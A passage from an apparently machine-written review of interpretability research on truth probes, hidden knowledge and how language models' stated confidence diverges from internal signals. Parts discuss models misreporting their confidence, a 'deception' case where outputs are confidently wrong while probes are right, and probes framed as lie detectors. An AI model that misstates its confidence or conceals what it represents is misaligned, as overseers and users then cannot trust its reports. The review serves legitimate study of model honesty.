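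Luo and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the verdict changed in this test, so the two groups were certain to differ on it. They therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they replaced the key words of a correctly answered question with those from another question, which made the answer wrong. The probe's verdict changed much more often in the question-anchored cases. In the second, they deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's estimates shifted a lot in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones.

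Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known subjects, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure ones. The models also answered the question-anchored cases more accurately. The probe therefore seems to rely on some relation between question and answer when the model has relevant knowledge, and on the answer alone when it doesn't.

An answer alone does not seem enough to determine whether it is right. For example, "It is Columbia" is correct for the capital of South Carolina and wrong for the capital of Ohio. If the probe makes the same prediction with the question deleted, it is probably picking up something that tends to accompany errors, perhaps the kind of answer the model produces when it guesses. The probe would still be useful for detecting errors, but it would not be checking the answer against the question.

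Luo and colleagues applied this distinction by adjusting the flow of information from question to answer according to the predicted type of signal. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 with an ordinary probe to 0.94 on PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.88 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. A single direction $w$ evidently misses some of the information in the activations.

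### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most probes of statements rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that two labels, true and false, are enough, which leaves no way to register that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learnt. For example, the statement that Bissau is in Congo is false, but it has no settled truth value for a model if the city never appeared in its training data. The third is that reading the last token alone is enough, but the model may not carry the information that far.

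When a probe has only two labels, true and false, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model has no information about the statement or that it has information the probe can't read. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore train three classifiers that use every token, one each for true, false and neither, and combine their outputs into three probabilities. For the "neither" class, they invented names that no model could have learnt anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

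The researchers tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Conventional probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even when given a rule for withholding judgment. The three-way probe performed better, including on topics it wasn't trained on. Its directions for truth and falsehood were also far from exact opposites, which they would have been if the models represented truth on a single scale from false to true.

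The third class may be narrower than its name implies. An invented name is an unfamiliar string of letters, and a classifier could detect the unfamiliarity without detecting any lack of support for the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are stand-ins and that real cases of missing knowledge need testing. Even if the classifier detects only unfamiliarity, their result fits with that of Cheang and colleagues. In both studies, having nothing stored about a subject leaves a distinctive trace in the activations, which a probe with two labels can easily misclassify as falsehood.

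### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether a case was question-anchored or answer-anchored. It achieved AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93, which they describe as a sign of the model's "self-awareness". This result shows that researchers can recover the distinction from the activations, but not whether anything in the model uses it.

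A probe can fully decode information that has no influence on the model's output. Suppose that the later layers depend on an activation $h$ only through a matrix product $Uh$. Any part of $h$ that $U$ maps to zero has no effect on what the model writes next, but a probe can read that part as easily as any other because the probe takes $h$ itself as input.

Studies of earlier language models found that probes can read properties from a model's activations that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover linguistic properties that the task did not require and, in artificial data, properties that the researchers had distributed at random. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a model's activations and measured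 how its predictions changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about truth with a story about an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't act on them. A probe is like the investor, and the model is like the uncle. The probe learns whatever transformation of the activations best predicts the labels, and only the probe is penalized for wrong predictions. One of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions for calling a representation a belief is therefore that the model uses it.

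To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along their truth direction and got the model to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs. They gave the model unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in", steered it along a probe's truth direction and then against it, and compared the effect on the right completion with the effect on a random one of the same length. The difference, measured in standard deviations of the leftover variation, was 0.44 for their own probe and 0.16 for the difference of averages that Marks and Tegmark had recommended. The probe from *Truth is Universal* scored 0.41, although it classified statements less accurately than theirs and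 transferred poorly to new topics. As with the linguistic properties, how well a probe predicted did not determine how much its direction affected the model.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that when models judge or complete simple statements, they use some of the information that truth probes read. The experiments do not show that a model's stated confidence depends on an internal signal of whether its own answer is correct. To show that, researchers would have to intervene on the signal and measure the change in the confidence that the model reports.

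## Correct answers that a model recognises but does not give

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones can also choose between several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from each model at temperature 1, then picked the one their error-detection probe scored highest. They compared the accuracy of these picks with that of greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, and with choosing among the 30 samples at random or by majority vote. If a model already gives the answers that its activations mark as correct, the probe should do no better than greedy decoding. For the chat version of Mistral-7b, the probe did better than greedy decoding on all three datasets they tried (trivia, Winobias and mathematics).

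### Gains by type of error

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers.

| Type | Pattern in the 30 answers |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | The model declines at least half the time |
| Consistently correct | At least half the answers are right (subtypes: all of them, or most) |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least half the time (subtypes: the right answer never appears, or appears at least once) |
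| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by five or less |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers appear (subtypes: the right one is never among them, or appears at least once) |

These types cover 96% of Mistral's errors on TriviaQA. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. When asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than twenty names, and the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once.

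The probe added little on questions that the model mostly got right. It added 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups where the model showed no preference for the right answer, namely those with a consistent wrong answer, two competing answers or many answers. For the group with many answers, the paper reports the gain in the subtype where the right answer never appears. Choosing among the samples could not succeed there, so the gain was presumably in the other subtype.

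Part of this pattern follows from how the questions were sorted. When one wrong answer makes up more than half of the samples, majority vote is wrong by definition, so a probe can only match or improve on it. The reverse holds when the right answer has the majority. For the consistently incorrect questions, random choice is a fairer baseline, and it would pick Blaenavon one time in 30. The improvement over all questions together doesn't depend on the sorting, so it is better evidence that the activations contain information not reflected in the model's choice of answer.

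### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to define this phenomenon and measure it. They define knowledge relative to a score, meaning any rule that uses the model to rate how likely an answer is to be right. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of right answers, including different wordings of the same answer, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. The degree of knowledge under a score $S$ is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

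$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $K_q$ is therefore nearly an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as 0. When $K_q$ equals 1, the researchers call this full knowledge. In principle they also average over phrasings of the question, but the experiments use only one.

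External scores, such as P(True), may use only the model's token probabilities. Internal scores may use activations as well. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of $n$ questions if some internal score $T$ beats every external score in the set $E$ by more than a margin $\Delta$, which excludes differences that could be due to chance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_{q_i}(T)>\max_{S\in E}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_{q_i}(S)+\Delta$$

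Suppose that the question is the capital of Australia, and that there are two right candidates and three wrong ones.

| Candidate | Right? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Perth | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Two right and three wrong candidates make six pairs. The external score puts "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth, and "The city of Canberra" above Perth, so it orders three pairs correctly and $K_q$ is 0.50. The internal score misorders only "The city of Canberra" and Sydney, so its $K_q$ is 5/6, or 0.83. If the internal score also beat this external score on average over many questions, and no other external score did better than this one, the model would have hidden knowledge.

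A score with a higher $K_q$ doesn't always select a better answer. A score that puts "Canberra" first and "The city of Canberra" last has a $K_q$ of 0.50 and selects a right answer. If it instead puts "Sydney" first and both right answers next, its $K_q$ rises to 0.67, but it selects a wrong answer.

### Measuring the gap

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions of four kinds: whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Three chat models of seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) answered each question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1. Another language model marked the answers. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidate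 answers.

There were three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. In all 12 combinations of model and kind of question, the probe ranked the candidates better than any of the external scores. The average relative gap was 40% (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a 40% gap). It was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%.

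P(True) was the best external score in every case, but the definition requires the probe to beat all external scores, and nobody can test them all. A better prompt for judging the answers could narrow the gap, and for Llama or Qwen a small improvement in the ranking would be enough to close it.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In 1,000 samples, Gemma never gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", although it did give "Volvo", which also counted as right. These are the scores for all six candidates:

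| Candidate | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Degree of knowledge** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

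The model has full knowledge of this fact under the probe's score, because the definition requires only that the correct candidates rank above the incorrect ones. But the probe's highest score was only 0.465, so if it were used as a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5, it would reject all six candidates. A random ordering would also put the two correct candidates on top one time in 15, so this case illustrates the phenomenon but is not much evidence for it.

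The evidence is how often such cases occur. All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. On about one in six of those, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate when it was added to them. A random score would rank the correct answer first equally often if each of these questions had only five distinct wrong answers, but 1,000 samples usually produce many more.

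Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, majority vote on 22.0%, the most probable sample on 22.3% and the probe's choice on 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe's choice was right on only about half of the questions that had a correct answer among the candidates. Adding the reference answer to the candidates whenever it was missing would have raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

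### Telling answers apart and telling questions apart

A probe can reach a high AUROC over many questions by detecting which questions the model is able to answer, but this doesn't help with choosing among answers to one question. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* describes a test in which probes can't rely on this difference between questions. Two older models, Llama 2 and OPT, answered each trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions on which about half of the answers were right. Probes trained on some of these questions and tested on others averaged between 55% and 60% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of probe had reached 83% with Llama 2 on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements.

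The probes in that study classified answers one at a time. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, cite it as evidence that internal states are only weakly useful for selecting answers. They tested selection directly on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as majority vote and far less accurate than a perfect selector. Within a single question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than a score based on how often each answer appeared. The within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the AUROC over all questions on every dataset. They conclude that the probe mostly detects which questions the model knows the answer to.

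Both tests may miss some of the information in the activations. Xi and colleagues probed the token just before the final answer, and the older study used the last token, but Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. Both results still agree fairly well with the small gain in *Inside-Out*. Probes distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, but much less reliably than their scores across mixed questions suggest.

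### What the training labels contribute

Gekhman and colleagues argue that the choice of training examples can make this problem worse. If researchers label whatever a model outputs, most of the right answers come from questions whose answers it has learned, and most of the wrong ones from questions whose answers it has not. A probe can then fit the labels by distinguishing the questions rather than the answers. They therefore used only questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. Because both answers in a pair are to the same question, the probe has to learn how the answers differ. This might explain why their probe did better than that of Xi and colleagues, but Gekhman and colleagues did not compare it with one trained on all the labelled outputs.

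The probe could learn to detect likely answers rather than correct ones, because the right answer in each training pair is the one the model gave by greedy decoding, while the wrong one is often improbable. The cases in which the probe ranked an unsampled answer first are evidence against this, because those answers were very unlikely under the model.

Training on the labels might also give the probe facts that the model lacks. The researchers kept the people, products and works in the test questions out of the training questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer, and on the model's initial representation of each token before any layer has processed it. These classifiers scored about 50% on new questions, the same as guessing, while a probe on the activations scored 64%. The facts therefore seem to come from the model, and the labels determine which feature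 of the activations the probe uses.

Labelled examples can improve a model's outputs too. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on GPT2-XL and, separately, trained the model itself on correct question-answer pairs. The retrained model's answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and by 4.0 points on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. The probe was more accurate by 1.7 points on a set of yes-no questions. Part of a probe's lead over a model's ordinary answers may therefore come from the labels used to train the probe.

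### Disagreements without hidden knowledge

Liu and colleagues also asked what lies behind disagreements between probes and outputs. They compared the two on the same three sets, with GPT2-XL and another early model, GPT-J, and distinguished three cases:

- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the output is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others.
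- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers took the word from earlier work and do not claim that the models intend to deceive.

Only the last case resembles a model that contains the right answer but gives another. If the output assigns 0.9 to a wrong answer and the probe assigns 0.52 to the right one, the probe counts as correct, but it only slightly favours the right answer. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions like this. Confident disagreements were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The models' own outputs were right only 50% to 51% of the time there, and the researchers think a better prompt would probably have changed the result.

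The outputs also contained information that the probes missed. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J on science questions, the output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%. This suggests that the model's answer and the probe's prediction come partly from different processes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads the model's real belief and the output distorts it.

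A shifted threshold can also make a model look as though it is concealing an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,200 logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" every time, while a probe separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.96. But the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89, because "YES" usually led by more when the argument was valid. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In versions with four and eight billion parameters, the probe's AUROC advantage over the output scores shrank to about 0.01.

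The result weakens claims that compare a probe only with the answers a model gives. It is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, which also compared its probe with P(True). Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the scores of two options, so it ranks candidates exactly as the difference between those scores would. Shifting the threshold doesn't change that ranking, and the probe still outperformed P(True). The gap nearly disappeared in Villuri and colleagues' experiments, but they used artificial tasks and small models, so the same may not hold for recalling facts.

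The researchers also tested what the probe was detecting by removing the premises. A probe could still classify the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.82, apparently because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid one but with the roles swapped, the AUROC fell from 0.92 with the premises to 0.59 without them. In those cases, at least, the activations reflected whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

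### Recognising an answer and knowing it

Gekhman and colleagues draw an analogy between a model that ranks an answer first but never gives it and a person with a word on the tip of their tongue. People in that state can't produce the word, but they usually recognise it when someone else says it. P(True) tests for similar recognition in a language model by having it judge an answer it is shown. In every setting, P(True) ranked candidate answers better than the model's probability of giving them did, so the models recognised some answers that they were unlikely to produce. It seems reasonable to call this recognition a form of knowledge.

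Hidden knowledge is, by definition, what the probe detects beyond the model's own judgments. On the Volvo question, P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and only the probe scored the correct one higher. If a person found two names equally convincing but a brain scan could distinguish the right one, the scan would show that the brain contains information about the answer. Most people would still hesitate to say that the person knows it.

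One reply is that the information must come from the model's training, since the probe learned nothing about Volvo. That supports the claim that the model stores something about the fact. But if knowledge also requires that the model can use the information to answer or to judge answers, the probe results don't establish that the model knows the fact. Many people would also require a grasp of related facts, which the researchers leave out. A model could rank "Paris" first as the capital of France without any sign that it represents Paris as a city in France.

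## Stated confidence compared with internal confidence

The experiments on hidden knowledge concern the answers a model gives, but a similar gap can exist between a model's internal signals and its stated confidence. Researchers measure this gap by comparing the stated confidence with either how consistently the model gives the same answer or a probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

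### Uncertainty phrases and consistency

When a model states its confidence in a phrase such as "I think" or "it is likely that", researchers can test whether the wording is faithful. They sample $K$ further replies to the same question and have another language model check whether each reply $R_k$ contradicts a given sentence $s$. The model's confidence in the sentence is the share of replies that don't contradict it:

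$$\mathrm{conf}(s)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\bigl[R_k\text{ contradicts }s\bigr]$$

A measure called cMFG compares a model's confidence in a sentence with how decisive the sentence would sound to a human reader. Confidence here is the share of further replies from the model that don't contradict the sentence. If three of ten replies contradict it, the confidence is 0.7, and a flat assertion overstates it. The measure doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as faithful if it asserts that answer firmly.

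Earlier studies of this kind found that models' wording often failed to match their consistency. But Liu and Cohan (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it the same way each time. They therefore defined each phrase's value as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. Values calculated from one set differed from the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. For sentences from a different set, the average difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

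The values of different phrases were also similar. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, their standard deviation within a set was only 8% of their mean. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets, but mainly because sentences with no hedge had a stable place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can apparently learn little from a model's choice of phrase beyond whether it hedged.

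*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests seven reasoning models on mathematical, scientific, legal and other problems. Reasoning did not automatically make the models' wording match their internal confidence more closely, and prompts that improve the match in ordinary models did not carry over. The study measured internal confidence using token probabilities, activations and agreement among samples, and the three measures gave different results for the same chain of thought. Whether a model's wording misreports its internal confidence therefore depends partly on the measure used.

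### Percentages near the maximum

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven small chat models 524 trivia questions and told them to give a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the percentages were 95 or higher, and two models never gave one below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

Cacioli classified the stated confidence of all seven models as invalid. The test counts any figure of 50 or more as high confidence. A model fails if over 95% of its figures fall on one side of that line, or if it gives high confidence to nearly all of its wrong answers. This standard is harsh, since Reporter B in the earlier example, with 0.95 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones, would fail even though it ranks its answers perfectly. The low AUROCs are better evidence of a problem. If a model gives almost every answer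 95%, no later adjustment can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among them.

The result applies to small models and one bare prompt. Cacioli also tried a prompt with ten verbal categories, but it included an instruction to rate "the answer above" and none to answer the question, and accuracy fell below 5% in most of the models.

A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its decision to answer a question. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Separately, they let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If $q$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns $q-2(1-q)=3q-2$ points on average, which is better than passing whenever $q$ is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. They passed on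 26.8% of those questions, although a 90% chance of being right would earn them 0.7 points on average for answering. Over all questions, stated confidence and the decision to answer had a rank correlation of −0.07, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to the model's chance of being right.

### Training and scoring as causes

One proposed cause is the training that turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this training worsens the calibration of token probabilities. Its effect on stated confidence is harder to test because base models rarely state their confidence in a usable form. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its base version, but could not because the base version used essentially two of the five verbal labels, "certain" and "no idea". Cacioli dropped a hypothesis before the study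 began because the base model gave no confidence figures.

There is better evidence that training can change a model's internal confidence without changing its wording to match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, changed models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive they sounded.

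Another explanation concerns how developers score answers during training. Many reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers, earning a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $q$ again be the probability that the answer is right, and let $p$ be the confidence the model states. The expected reward is

$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0=q$$

whatever the value of $p$. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to state an accurate figure. It also favours guessing, because declining to answer earns nothing and a guess might succeed. Sarfati and colleagues note that such rewards treat a confident error like a cautious guess, and that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. This accounts for stated confidence being unreliable, but not for its being too high rather than too low. Something else, such as confident examples in the training data, would have to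 explain the direction.

A score can instead depend on $p$. The forecasting prompts that Sarfati and colleagues used tell the model that it will score $-(1-p)^2$ for a right answer and $-1-p^2$ for a wrong one. The expected score and its derivative are

$$E(p)=-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)(1+p^2),\qquad E'(p)=2(q-p)$$

The derivative is zero only at $p=q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected score is then $q^2-1$, which rises with $q$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Even with this rule in the prompt, the forecasting model stated about 50% confidence on average but was right about 37% of the time. Explaining a scoring rule to a model evidently doesn't guarantee that it will state its confidence accurately.

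### Three sources of a gap

When a probe predicts errors better than stated confidence does, there are three possible sources of its advantage:

- **A wrong scale.** The stated figures rank the answers as well as the probe does, but the figures themselves are too high or too low. Relabelling them repairs this.
- **Missing information.** The model states the same confidence for answers that the probe can tell apart. Relabelling cannot repair this.
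- **The probe's labels.** The probe has learnt from thousands of marked answers to similar questions, and stated confidence has had no such help.

The Brier score can separate scale from information. If $\bar z$ is the overall share of right answers, and the bins are those used for ECE, the score is approximately

$$\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\bar z\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

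Relabelling can reduce the reliability term to zero but can't raise the resolution, because answers with the same stated confidence still have the same value after relabelling. Ghosh and colleagues computed these terms for the 842 questions described earlier, again after adjusting for calibration.

| Measure | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
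| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Since 28% of the answers were right, the uncertainty term is 0.202, which is also the maximum resolution. Stated confidence reached about 16% of that maximum, the probe 25% and agreement among samples 31%. The reliability terms are all small, so the differences in Brier score come almost entirely from resolution.

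Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict from the question alone whether ten sampled answers would disagree. This is an unusual target, and it meant the probe never learned which answers were correct. Its advantage over stated confidence is therefore more informative, but the study is a weaker test of probes in general, since a probe trained on correctness might have matched or beaten agreement among samples.

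### A forecasting model with a wrong scale

Sarfati and colleagues compared stated and internal confidence more directly. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Eternis, which built the forecasting model. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with feedback from people, who then reviewed the results. The 8-billion-parameter model reads a question about a news event, usually with some retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer and a probability. In the experiments, it made ten forecasts for each of 302 questions.

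Their probe pools the activations of all the tokens at one layer. If $X$ is the table of activations, with one row for each of $N$ tokens, the probe computes

$$\phi(X)=\frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR)$$

and takes a weighted sum of the entries. The matrices $L$ and $R$, which the probe learns along with the weights, each reduce an activation to 64 numbers. The result records which pairs of these numbers tend to be large together. The researchers tried three ways of pooling at 36 layers and seven points in the text, and chose layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. They seem to have chosen it from results on the test questions, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is.

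They also trained probes for two general-purpose models from the GLM family, and for these they chose the layer on separate validation questions.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecaster, the two measures rank forecasts equally well and differ only in calibration, as they would if stated confidence were on the wrong scale. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.75, for example, were right only 44% of the time. As with reporter B, a record of past forecasts would be enough to correct these figures. The probe is better calibrated because it was trained on such a record, which pushes its output towards the observed share of right answers. Training on labelled outcomes does not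 guarantee good calibration, however. Another type of probe trained on the same data ranked forecasts well but remained overconfident.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The equal AUROCs support a more modest conclusion, that stated confidence separates correct from incorrect forecasts about as well as the probe does, but its values are too high. The two could still be wrong about different forecasts, in which case each would contain information that the other lacks. Stated confidence was also worse at separating correct from incorrect forecasts on unfamiliar material, with its AUROC falling to 0.59 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage.

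The stated probability and the probe's estimate also respond to evidence in similar ways. In 1,792 cases, the researchers removed one article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, then recorded how much each measure changed. The sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the direction was the same 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than 0.05 while the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these cases. Here the stated probability reflects the missing article and only the written reasoning does not, although Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector.

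Stated confidence barely depends on that reasoning. The researchers forced the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster to answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning block. The confidence it then stated had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its usual confidence on the main test set, and of 0.87 and 0.78 on two others. On 67% of questions in the main set, the immediate answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on that set by only 1.9 percentage points.

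In the 8B version, probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Both the internal signal and the stated confidence therefore seem to depend mostly on the question and the articles. As with P(IK), a signal that is fixed before the model answers can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Missing information in two general-purpose models

For the GLM models, the probe's AUROC is about 0.1 higher than that of stated confidence. A wrong scale can't explain this gap, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Leakage is one alternative explanation. The probe's input included the model's reasoning up to the final answer, and that reasoning often contained a draft answer or a probability that the probe could use.

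Sarfati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the affected forecasts. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 of 2,960 forecasts remained, and the probe's AUROC was still higher by 0.110 (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 remained that also had a usable stated confidence, and the probe's advantage was 0.055 (interval −0.006 to 0.111). This second result doesn't establish that the probe ranks forecasts better, but the sample is too small to rule that out. GLM-4.5-Air provides clearer evidence that a probe can recover information missing from stated confidence.

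### How much the labels help

The GLM probes were trained on 11,835 graded forecasts. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed near chance, and reasoning length did not explain the signal in GLM-4.5-Air. Neither check shows whether a classifier trained on the same labels, but given only the text, could have done as well.

Ghosh and colleagues did make this kind of check, by training a simple classifier on the words of each question to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the classifier's AUROC averaged 0.81 over the 11 combinations of model and dataset in which they considered the probe valid, compared with 0.88 for the probe at its best layer. At the earliest layer where the probe worked, it outperformed the classifier in only two of the 11. Much of what a probe appears to read from the activations can therefore come from the labels and the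 wording of the question. The activations added more on school mathematics, where the classifier's AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.63 and the probes' were 0.68 to 0.75.

A probe may outperform stated confidence because it was trained on labels of right and wrong answers. Comparing stated confidence with a measure that needs no labels avoids this problem. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of the first output token's probabilities. Since the entropy measure used no labels, stated confidence was missing information present in the model's output probabilities. A probe at the last layer reached 0.81, but its lead over entropy could come from the activations or from its labels. Labels can also help stated confidence, as fine-tuning raised its AUROC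 to 0.77 in an exploratory run.

Sarfati and colleagues used labels to relabel stated confidence. They first trained Qwen3-8B with a method that optimises reasoning and stated confidence separately, so that calibration can improve without reducing accuracy. They then tested it on 145 competition mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. They had trained its probe on a different set of problems. Relabelled stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, though neither is well calibrated.

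The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the best of the other measures. Relabelling therefore removed the probe's advantage in calibration but not in ranking. The remaining advantage may come partly from information missing from stated confidence and partly from what the probe learnt from its labels.

### Errors earlier in the reasoning

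A probe can also detect something relevant to the answer without predicting whether the answer is right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and silently replaced the answer to one step with a wrong one. They used five kinds of error, such as adding one to the result or multiplying it by ten. They tested four small models, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

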